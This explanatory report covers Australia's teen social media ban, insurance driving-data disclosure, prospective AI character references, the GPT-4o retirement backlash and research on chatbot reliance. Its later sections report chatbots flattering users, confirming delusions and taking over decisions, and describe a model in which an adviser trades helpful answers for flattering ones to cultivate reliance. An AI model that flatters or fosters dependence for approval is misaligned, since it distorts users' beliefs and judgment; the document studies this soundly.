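*Why Bans Fail* looked at 14- and 15-year-olds, who are more likely to have had accounts to begin with. In March and early April 2026, 63.8 percent of them had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 percent of Australians aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older one, about 27 percent of its would-be users were complying. The true share may be lower, because use rises with age anyway.

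Compliance then got worse. A revised version, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, reports that adherence among 14- and 15-year-olds fell from about 25 percent four months after the law took effect to about 5 percent two months later. Other research points the same way:

- Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, reported in June on a study that found 85 percent of Australians aged 12 to 15 still using social media.
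- In a small study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, described in Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use in July 2026 was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024.

### Waiting for everyone else to leave

The product market trap helps to explain why so few teenagers left. On average, the 14- and 15-year-olds whom Bursztyn and colleagues asked thought that 30 percent of their peers were complying, and said that 68 percent would have to comply before they would. So they would stay off a platform only if no more than about a third of their peers were on it. The student in the worked example had a tipping point of half. A law that lowers use from 87 to 64 percent leaves it well above both thresholds.

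This model, like Schmelz and Bowles's model of vaccination, estimates where compliance would settle as people react to one another. Bursztyn and colleagues calculated from the teenagers' answers that compliance could sustain itself only at about 15 percent. Compliance later fell to 5 percent, so the model seems to have predicted the direction correctly but not the exact level.

Close friends appear to matter most. Among teenagers who believed that none of their five closest friends still used a banned platform, 15 percent had used one in the past week, compared with 86 percent of those who believed all five did. Friends may not have caused this difference, because teenagers tend to choose friends who are like them. The survey also found that teenagers saw those who complied with the ban as less popular. The reverse happened with smoking, where groups of friends quit together and the remaining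 smokers moved to the edges of their social circles.

Bursztyn, who worked on both the student experiment and the Australian surveys, founded and runs a company that develops tools to help people spend less time online. His co-author Angela Duckworth also holds shares in it. They disclose this and say the company had no role in the Australian research, but the company could gain if governments concluded that bans need to be combined with other tools.

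Weak enforcement is a simpler explanation for many of the surviving accounts. In the regulator's survey, 50.2 percent of children who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, which was the most common reason given. In addition, 37.1 percent had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2 percent said the platform had misjudged their age. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes platforms that let children repeat the same age check until they passed. In its March 2026 compliance update, eSafety (2026) said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. If the companies reliably kept children out, it would matter much less how many peers each child wanted to see leave before leaving too.

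There are also small signs that social pressure is easing. eSafety found that the share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent, mainly among those with children aged 10 to 12. The law has its best chance with children this young, because it can keep them from opening an account rather than make them give one up. But the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, again mainly among parents of younger children and of girls.

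### Other countries and the case against bans

Despite the disappointing results, more than a dozen other countries had adopted, drafted or proposed comparable laws by April 2026, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) lists France, Portugal, Austria and Denmark among those planning restrictions for 2026. In the United States, nine states had passed laws on minors' use of social media by late 2025, though some only require a parent's permission or limit the use of algorithms.

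Not all critics of these laws deny that social media can do harm. Some stress how much young people rely on it to talk to one another and follow the news. Others worry about the age checks, because a platform may have to check adults too in order to find out who is under 16. It could do this by estimating their age from their face or asking for identity documents. The checks could therefore increase data collection on adults, including parents who want less of it for their children.

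The evidence of harm is disputed. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* describes a talk by the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers, a prominent critic of the bans, and discusses why her side is losing the argument. Three months after Australia's law took effect, most children reported little or no change in their well-being, and 65.4 percent said the restrictions had not affected them. But most of those who had used the platforms were still using them, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

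### When a popular product can still be restricted

Australia was able to pass its law partly because it was meant to protect children. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government has compared the law to the minimum drinking age. Most adults accept that a child's choice to drink does not settle whether she should be allowed to. Children also cannot vote, but their parents can, and about two-thirds of the parents in the regulator's survey at least somewhat supported the law both before and after it took effect. TikTok's adult users in the United States had no guardians voting on their behalf. Companies can still challenge the Australian law in court, as Reddit has done in the country's highest court.

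The law was probably easier to accept because, unlike the first Dutch smart meter bills, it includes no penalties for families. Only 22 percent of the banned teenagers believed they would face any personal consequences for breaking the rule. But the lack of a penalty also makes the law easier to ignore.

Supporters of bans also argue that a law could get everyone to leave social media at the same time, so that no teenager has to leave alone. *There Is a Better Way to Get Kids Off Screens* (Bursztyn and Sunstein, 2026) describes a teenager who quits and becomes the only one missing from the group chat where her friends make plans. Australia's ban has not yet made teenagers leave together, because most of them can see that their friends are still on the platforms.

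By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted cellphones in schools, as Bursztyn and colleagues note. Teachers can enforce these rules because they can see a phone on a desk, much as a shopkeeper can ask a young customer for identification before selling alcohol. A student who puts her phone away during school hours also knows that her classmates have done the same.

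TikTok's blackout shows that a platform can also disappear overnight for every adult in a country, but it did not last because no president was willing to maintain it. By contrast, Australia's law restricting children's access to social media has political support but leaves most of them online.

Bursztyn and colleagues think broad bans for adults are unlikely and hard to justify, because many people benefit from the platforms. They would rather regulate the features that make staying away painful, for instance by changing the default number and type of notifications or by looking more closely at what platforms hide from people without accounts. Such rules would let people who like a platform keep using it. They might also be easier to pass, since many users seem unlikely to lobby Congress to protect their notifications.

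## Driving data, credit scores and AI character references

A driver who refuses to share her driving data with her insurer loses little at first, unlike a teenager who stays off Instagram and misses her friends' plans. But as safer drivers share their data for a discount, the insurer has more reason to suspect that she drives badly. Economists call this *unraveling*. People with the best records disclose voluntarily, which makes those who don't look worse, until nearly everyone discloses. AI Frontiers predicts that AI assistants will spread unraveling to most of life by vouching for their users' character. Car insurance offers the best evidence on whether nearly everyone does end up disclosing.

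### How silence becomes a bad sign

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the logic with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples, but they can't count them before paying. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says that a box contains "at least six", buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. His best policy is to give the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to reveal.

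Suppose five drivers cost an insurer $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year, and the insurer charges what it expects to pay. With no data, it charges everyone the average, $800. The cheapest driver then shares her data and pays $400. The other four cost $900 on average, so their price rises, and the next driver has a reason to share too.

| Who has shared so far | Price for the silent | Next driver's price if she shares | Her total if sharing also costs her $150 |
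|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $800 | $400 | $550 |
| The $400 driver | $900 | $600 | $750 |
| The $400 and $600 drivers | $1,000 | $800 | $950 |
| The $400, $600 and $800 drivers | $1,100 | $1,000 | $1,150 |
| All but the $1,200 driver | $1,200 | $1,200 | Never reached |

If sharing takes no effort and involves no loss of privacy, the process continues until only the $1,200 driver withholds her data, and the insurer can infer exactly what she costs. If each driver values the effort and lost privacy at $150, the process stops earlier. The $1,000 driver's total burden would be $1,150 if she shared, but she pays only $1,100 if she doesn't, so she and the $1,200 driver both withhold their data.

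With many drivers spread evenly over the range, the price for those who don't share their data is halfway between the costs of insuring the best and the worst of them. A driver then declines to share if the cost of insuring her is within $300 of the cost for the worst driver. That $300 is twice the cost of sharing, so halving the cost of sharing would halve the number of drivers who decline.

The insurer collects $4,000 whether or not anyone shares, so sharing only changes how the drivers split the bill. After the $150 cost, the $400 and $600 drivers are better off than when nobody shared, and the other three are worse off. The $800 driver shares her data and loses $150. As in a product market trap, she opts in because others have, though she would prefer that nobody could.

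The argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman's seller can prove what he says at almost no cost, and buyers know he has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. If an insurer can't tell whether a driver is hiding bad driving or just has no smartphone, the lack of data is a much weaker sign of bad driving.

### Drivers who turned down the discount

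In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the legal scholar Scott Peppet described a driver whose insurer, Progressive, tracked his Chevy Tahoe in exchange for up to 25 percent off his premium. About ten thousand customers had enrolled in that program. By 2020, 8.2 million American policyholders were sharing driving data with an insurer (MacInnis and Carbone, *The Journey to Build the Auto Insurer of the Future*, 2021), and by 2024 more than 21 million were (Carrier Management, *What if your car insurance reflected how you actually drive*, 2026).

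AI Frontiers also uses the figure of 21 million, but for drivers instead of policyholders. Both counts come from the IoT Insurance Observatory, an industry think tank whose members include the insurer Allstate. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so even if many of these policies cover a couple or a family, most drivers still don't share their driving data with insurers. A survey by LexisNexis, which sells data about drivers to insurers, similarly found that 22 percent of drivers used their data to get a discount (InsuranceNewsNet's *More drivers accept telematic tracking for insurance, studies show*).

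The essay's discounts of "up to 40%" are within the range Peppet found in insurers' offers, some of which went up to 60 percent. But these are maximums, so they are a poor guide to what a typical driver saves.

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) is the most direct test of unraveling. It covers more than a million customers of a large American insurer between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a small monitoring device into their car for up to six months. Those who did got an immediate discount and could earn a lower price later. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, as the theory predicts, but few drivers accepted overall, and the unmonitored group did not unravel.

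Jin and Vasserman estimated that being monitored bothered the average customer as much as losing $93. That would not stop the unraveling in the five-driver example, where the $1,000 driver would lose $1,093 by sharing and $1,100 by staying silent. If the insurer had charged silent drivers much more, it would have lost some of them to rivals that didn't ask for data. Unraveling therefore depends on how easily people can get the old terms elsewhere. The study ends in 2016, when far fewer drivers shared data, so the pressure on the rest may have grown since.

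Monitoring also made drivers 30 percent safer while the device was in the car. Jin and Vasserman calculated that customers and the insurer together gained the equivalent of 1.7 percent of premiums, nearly two-thirds of it from safer driving. Fewer crashes benefit everyone on the road, whereas sharing in the five-driver example only redistributed money.

### Drivers who did not know they were sharing

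Some American drivers never got to choose whether to share their driving data. From 2016 to 2024, the carmaker General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of customers in Smart Driver, a feature it promoted as a way to improve their driving. According to the FTC, the enrollment process was so confusing that some customers didn't know they had signed up. GM collected some drivers' locations every three seconds. It sold records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to companies that compile reports on consumers, and insurers used those reports to set prices or refuse coverage. One customer complained that they were paying GM and it was now making them pay more for insurance.

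This was an extension of use, since people had signed up for driving tips or emergency help. It was not unraveling, because drivers had no chance to refuse, so nobody could draw conclusions from a refusal.

The New York Times reported on the practice in 2024, and GM ended the program that year. In January 2026 the FTC finalized an order that bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires it to get drivers' express consent for twenty years. GM agreed in May to pay California $12.75 million. In October it agreed to pay another $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia, as Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026) reports. GM said the October settlement reinforced steps it had already taken. The two settlements total nearly twelve times the roughly $20 million that GM reportedly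 earned from selling the data to two brokers.

Resistance worked here, but it began only after eight years and a newspaper investigation. Officials of both parties brought the October case, and their argument was easy to make because GM had promised not to sell the data without permission. An insurer that openly offers a discount breaks no such promise. In letters to people who commented on the order, the FTC (2026) noted that GM owners could still send their driving data directly to insurers for a discount. Requiring consent stops secret sales but doesn't help a driver whose price rises because others have consented.

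### Credit scores and Zhima Credit

AI Frontiers offers the FICO credit score as an example of where unraveling leads. The score shows how much people can lose by withholding information, but it is poor evidence that voluntary disclosure led to this, because borrowers don't volunteer their records. Lenders report loans and missed payments to credit bureaus, and American law lets them do so without asking the borrower each time. Peppet calls this "sorting", in which companies judge people from records they gather elsewhere. Unraveling is instead a risk of what he calls "signaling", in which people supply verified facts about themselves.

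Some businesses outside lending also use credit records. Jin and Vasserman list late payments and bankruptcies among the facts that car insurers use to set prices. A careful driver with a bad credit record may have more reason than most to accept a monitor, because it can show the insurer how carefully she drives.

Zhima Credit, which the Chinese company Ant Group launched in 2015, is closer to voluntary disclosure. It gives users of Ant's payment app, Alipay, a score from 350 to 950. People with high scores have been able to get faster loan approvals, rent things without a deposit and show their score on a dating site. AI Frontiers repeats the company's claim of more than 700 million authenticated users, about half of China's population. Authenticated users are people whose identity Zhima has confirmed, so the figure doesn't show how many use their score, or how shops and landlords treat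 those who don't.

Sign-ups can also be a poor measure of choice. In January 2018 Alipay apologized because its popular summary of users' yearly spending included a pre-ticked box agreeing to Zhima's terms. Where the score's main benefit is avoiding a deposit, someone without a score can pay the deposit, a fixed and visible cost that doesn't rise as more people share their scores.

China's central bank never gave Zhima its own license to run a personal credit bureau. In 2018 it licensed a joint company in which Zhima held 8 percent. AI Frontiers attributes this to the government's wish to control the system itself. Officials had also complained that Zhima and similar firms were not independent enough of the businesses that would use their scores. Under either explanation, the state limited Zhima, and there is no sign that users had turned against it.

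### An assistant that vouches for its user

In 2011, Peppet foresaw something like an AI reference. He imagined a "personal prospectus", a collection of a person's verified health, bank, school and criminal records that she could share with a click. One website already let tenants and job applicants send landlords and employers their eviction history or the results of a drug test.

AI Frontiers also describes software that can interpret such a file. An assistant with access to someone's messages, calendar and bank account could attest that she is reliable at work, committed to her friends and honest with money. Online daters might be the first to use these references, to show that their profiles are accurate.

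The essay describes AI character references as something future assistants could provide and names no company that offers them now. Anyone can already ask a chatbot with a memory to describe her character, but a landlord who received the description couldn't tell what she had told the chatbot or how she had worded the request. How common these references become depends on whether they can be cheap, believable and comprehensive.

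AI character references will probably be cheap to produce, but they require people to be watched. If six months of data on braking and speed bothered people as much as losing $93, a record of their private conversations should bother them much more. AI Frontiers makes the good counterpoint that people will already have given their assistants this access to get help with daily tasks. By the time a landlord asks for a reference, the assistant has the data, and the tenant only has to let an outsider see its judgment. On this account, adopting an assistant for convenience makes people less reluctant to disclose later, so fewer will withhold a reference.

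Making references believable is harder. Grossman distinguished between a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, and a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is easy to make and almost impossible to verify. A statement that a contractor finished 38 of her last 40 jobs on time can be checked, like the diamond's weight, but a statement that she is a loyal friend is more like the doctor's claim, even if it comes from an AI that has read all her messages.

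People would also try to game the references. A user could keep a second assistant for anything embarrassing, or ask three assistants for a reference and send only the most favorable. Milgrom's result fails if the recipient can't detect this selection. The assistant's maker may also prefer to flatter a paying customer. AI Frontiers answers that selective use would be hard to keep up and that recipients would give more weight to fuller records, though they could do so only if they could tell how full a record is.

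A record can be useful even if people behave better while observed. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers' scores still predicted their risk well after the device was gone, even though they had driven more carefully while it was there. Insurers could check the scores against later accidents. Employers could similarly check AI character references against missed deadlines, but it is hard to say what the comparable outcome would be for a friend or a partner.

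Even a fairly accurate reference could harm many honest people. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 job applicants are dishonest and that an assistant judges 90 percent of each group correctly. It flags 45 of the dishonest applicants and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are honest. Such errors may not stop references from spreading, since Jin and Vasserman found that the precision of driving scores had little effect on whether people agreed to monitoring.

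As for comprehensiveness, AI Frontiers notes that heavy users spend dozens of hours a week with chatbots, and that smart glasses and earbuds could record much of the rest of their week. But people who expect their assistant to report on them have a reason to tell it less. Demand for references could therefore shrink the record meant to make them credible, unless the assistant is so useful that people confide in it anyway.

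### What a law can forbid

AI Frontiers argues that privacy law can restrain governments and companies but "cannot stop individuals from opting in". Peppet agreed that the usual kind of privacy law, which gives people control over their data, is little use against unraveling. A landlord can ask a tenant to hand over the records she controls. But he described three kinds of rule that could help, and each already exists in some form.

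| Rule | Whom it restricts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | The recipient | Illinois bars most employers from asking about applicants' credit history | People can still volunteer the information |
| Don't tell | The person with the information | Some American states ban photographs of marked ballots, so voters can't prove how they voted | It limits the speech of the people it protects |
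| Don't use | The recipient | California bars insurers from setting car insurance prices with driving data | It can be hard to prove what influenced a decision |

A ban on insurers using driving data can protect drivers who don't know their data is being sold and so have no chance to refuse. GM sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians, just as it did elsewhere. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), their premiums did not rise as a result, unlike those of drivers in other states, probably because insurers in California could not use the data.

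Federal law combines two of these rules for genetic data. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 generally forbids health insurers and employers to ask for genetic information, and forbids them to use it in setting premiums or hiring. Someone with excellent genes can't trade them for a cheaper health plan, and the insurer can't charge her neighbor more for keeping his results private. A worker's compliance doesn't excuse an employer for asking. In 2015 a jury awarded $2.2 million, later reduced under a legal cap, to two Georgia warehouse workers whose employer had asked them for cheek swabs. The act doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, however, so people with good results may still have a reason to disclose them to those insurers.

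So the essay is wrong about law in general, but bans on use have drawbacks. In the five-driver example, such a ban returns everyone to $800, which is twice what the safest driver costs to insure. It also removes an incentive to drive carefully. A ban on using genetic data removes no such incentive, because people can't improve their genes to earn a discount. Character falls somewhere in between, since a reference might encourage people to be honest or merely to act well in front of their assistant.

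Monitoring can also spread more slowly when the data is less profitable to collect. Jin and Vasserman modeled a rule that would force the insurer to share its monitoring data with rivals. The insurer would then have less reason to pay drivers for the data, because it could no longer earn the money back later. Fewer drivers would agree to be monitored, but customers would be worse off overall. Data portability can help people leave a product, and in this case it would also keep some of them from signing up for monitoring.

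American law may already apply to some AI references. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 defines a consumer report to include information about a person's "character" and "general reputation" that a reporting agency supplies for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. A company that sold AI references directly to employers might therefore have to follow the act's rules on accuracy and disputes. It is less clear whether the act would apply if the user requested the reference and forwarded it herself, as AI Frontiers predicts.

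These rules work best on insurers, employers and landlords, whose decisions leave records and who already answer to regulators. They would do little in dating, another area where AI Frontiers predicts pressure to share. A legislature could hardly forbid people to ask for a reference before a first date, or find out why someone cancelled the date.

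## Chatbots and reliance that grows with use

An AI assistant can vouch for its user's character only if she confides in it, and many people already confide in chatbots. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some became so attached to one version that they protested when its maker, OpenAI, took it away. Unlike the people who fought smart meters, they were trying to keep a technology. Their attachment suggests that reliance on a chatbot can deepen with use, but other kinds of evidence are needed to tell how often that happens and whether it harms anyone.

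### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

ChatGPT runs on AI models that OpenAI replaces from time to time. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was the default for 451 days, according to Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Once an account had GPT-5, it lost access to the older models, and old conversations opened in GPT-5.

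Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. OpenAI reversed its decision within a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on August 8 that the company would bring the model back for paying subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He called the sudden withdrawal of models that people depended on for work "a mistake", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He also said OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

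The reprieve lasted six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to other models and had liked GPT-4o's warmth. It added that newer models let users choose a friendlier tone and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested even more than in August, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

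According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, programmers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, a paid service for building software on its models. Some users tried to make their own copies through the API. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the campaign was still going in October, when OpenAI was about to close the oldest API version. One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the finished model without its training data or methods.

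In August OpenAI removed the default model for everyone at once, without warning. By January it was removing an old model used by only a small group, with two weeks' notice. The group was small partly because most people had moved to newer models and partly because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. Amazon's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting was similarly easy to remove because few people had access to it and few used it.

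OpenAI also had reasons to want users to be less attached. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Users' attachment thus made GPT-4o harder to remove for a while, delaying a change that was partly meant to protect them.

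### Who protested, and how many

OpenAI did not say how many people its 0.1 percent represented. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the number at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers instead to ChatGPT's 800 million or more weekly users, the number is at least 800,000. Neither figure includes free users who would have chosen GPT-4o if they could.

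Far fewer people campaigned in public. Yiwen Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13 percent described depending on it for work or similar tasks, including 6 percent that did both. Some users had named their companion and thought it could exist only on GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Leaving is very hard for such a person, because she can't take Rui to a rival company.

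Users also objected to having no say. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52 percent) also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. This resembles control aversion, although OpenAI was taking something away rather than ordering anyone to use it. The evidence is thin because there were only 31 such posts, and Lai identified them by matching words, so they may come from people who like to write in political language.

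In the larger collection, 22,879 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent the way the model talked, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. Only 2 percent of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. Yiwen Wu sorted the posts with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and people have so far checked only the reasons given in a sample of 200. The people who use the hashtag are the ones who minded most, so neither study shows how a typical user felt.

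Attachment is not always harmful. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, though she expected some users to grieve for it as they would for a friend. Researchers can't find out whether users come to harm without seeing what those users say to chatbots in private.

### Handing decisions to Claude

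*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so the company helped assess its own product. The other two co-wrote the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues that set out the argument for gradual disempowerment, so the four did not all have the same interests.

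The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express what she thinks.

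On this definition, neither taking advice nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where she wants to go.

Researchers can rarely tell from one conversation what a person really values. The study therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, as follows:

1. A small Claude model screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
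2. A larger Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.
4. The software grouped similar cases and summarized them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' private conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
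|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | A user says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The most common severe problem appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software, which accounted for roughly 40 percent of use.

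Users often asked for this kind of help. Some asked Claude to write their messages to a partner or a date, sent them almost unchanged, and came back for more. A few later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Most people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude confirmed kept believing them.

The true rates could be higher or lower. Someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude, so the study probably missed some harm. But severe cases are so rare that even occasional false alarms could greatly inflate the measured rate. If the software wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. In tests, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but it could still confuse moderate with severe.

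### More common, and better rated

Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent.

The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. A shift toward personal topics explains only part of it, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have made fewer ordinary mistakes, so that people had less reason to rate technical conversations and personal ones made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They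 also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether any one person came to rely on Claude more.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, even when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or judgment, which they often said they regretted. People seem to object once they recognize the harm, but users who had adopted a false belief would still have thought it was true.

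These ratings would matter more if companies trained chatbots to maximize them. The researchers tested a preference model, software that predicts which answers people will like and helps train the chatbot. They used 360 artificial conversations designed to get Claude to take over a decision. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering responses were. At least in this test, Anthropic's training neither strongly rewarded taking over nor reliably discouraged it.

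### Does use weaken skill or judgment?

Controlled experiments show cause and effect more reliably because researchers decide who gets the AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some students at a Turkish high school a chatbot for math practice. Students with an ordinary version solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam that allowed no AI. A third group's chatbot withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. This group did even better in practice and scored about the same on the exam as students without a chatbot.

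Professionals can run into the same problem when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Users who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write everything, but they chose how to use it and may have been keener to learn.

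Both experiments concern skills that people failed to learn. It is harder to show that people lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors who used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) found that in examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors detected at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterward. Because the study was not an experiment, the drop may have had another cause, such as a change in the doctors' workload or patients.

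Judgment can suffer too, at least in the short run. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments support the pattern in the Claude ratings, but they measured reactions to brief encounters rather than a habit built up over months.

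*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment that assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation, by text or voice and on personal or impersonal topics. The assigned kind of conversation made no significant difference to loneliness or emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent, but loneliness may also have led people to use it more. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so it cannot show how using one compares with not using one.

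How a chatbot responds thus seems to matter more than whether people use one. A chatbot that withholds answers can protect learning, and one that flatters users can distort their judgment and make them want to come back. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people let an AI make more and more of their decisions.

### A model of growing reliance

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the mathematician Adam Oberman (2026) considers an AI that can only give advice. It can't spend money or send messages itself, as an AI agent can, and the user is free to ignore it. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone.

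The model uses one number, *e*, for reliance, the share of her decisions that follow the advice. After each round of advice it changes like this:

e(next) = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here *h* is how much a message builds reliance, and *d* is how much reliance fades each round. The term (1 − e) is the share of decisions she still makes herself, so reliance grows more slowly as she has fewer decisions left to hand over.

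As a hypothetical example, suppose that h = 0.1 and d = 0.05 and that she starts with no reliance. Then e = 0.1 after one round and 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.185 after two.

| Rounds of advice that builds reliance | Share of decisions that follow it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 64% |

Reliance levels off at h/(h + d), or two-thirds, where each round's growth equals its fading. It gets halfway there in about 4 rounds, but if the messages then stop building reliance, it takes about 14 rounds to fall by half. The rise is faster because h and d both help to close the gap to two-thirds, which shrinks by 15 percent each round, while reliance later fades by only 5 percent a round. With these numbers, a habit that formed in a week could take more than three weeks to halve.

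### When cultivating reliance pays

Oberman next gives the adviser a motive, which is to earn the user's approval in every round. Oberman also assumes that users who rely on the adviser more approve of it more, because they second-guess it less. In each round, the adviser can either give the most helpful answer or *cultivate* reliance with an answer that is more engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Cultivating reliance loses it some approval now but gains it a little extra in every later round.

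Whether the investment pays depends on how much the adviser values the future. Let *g* be the weight it gives to approval one round later, so that 0.95 means it counts the next round's approval as worth 95 percent of this round's. Let *c* be the approval it gives up by cultivating, and *a* the extra approval it would earn from a user who relied on it completely. Cultivating pays if

g > c / (ah + c(1 − d)).

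Oberman's own example uses h = 0.01, d = 0, c = 0.1 and a = 1, so reliance grows more slowly than in the illustration above and does not fade. The threshold for g is then about 0.91. An adviser with g = 0.95 is patient enough to cultivate reliance in an open-ended relationship, but doing so may not be worthwhile if each session has a fixed length and reliance returns to zero afterward.

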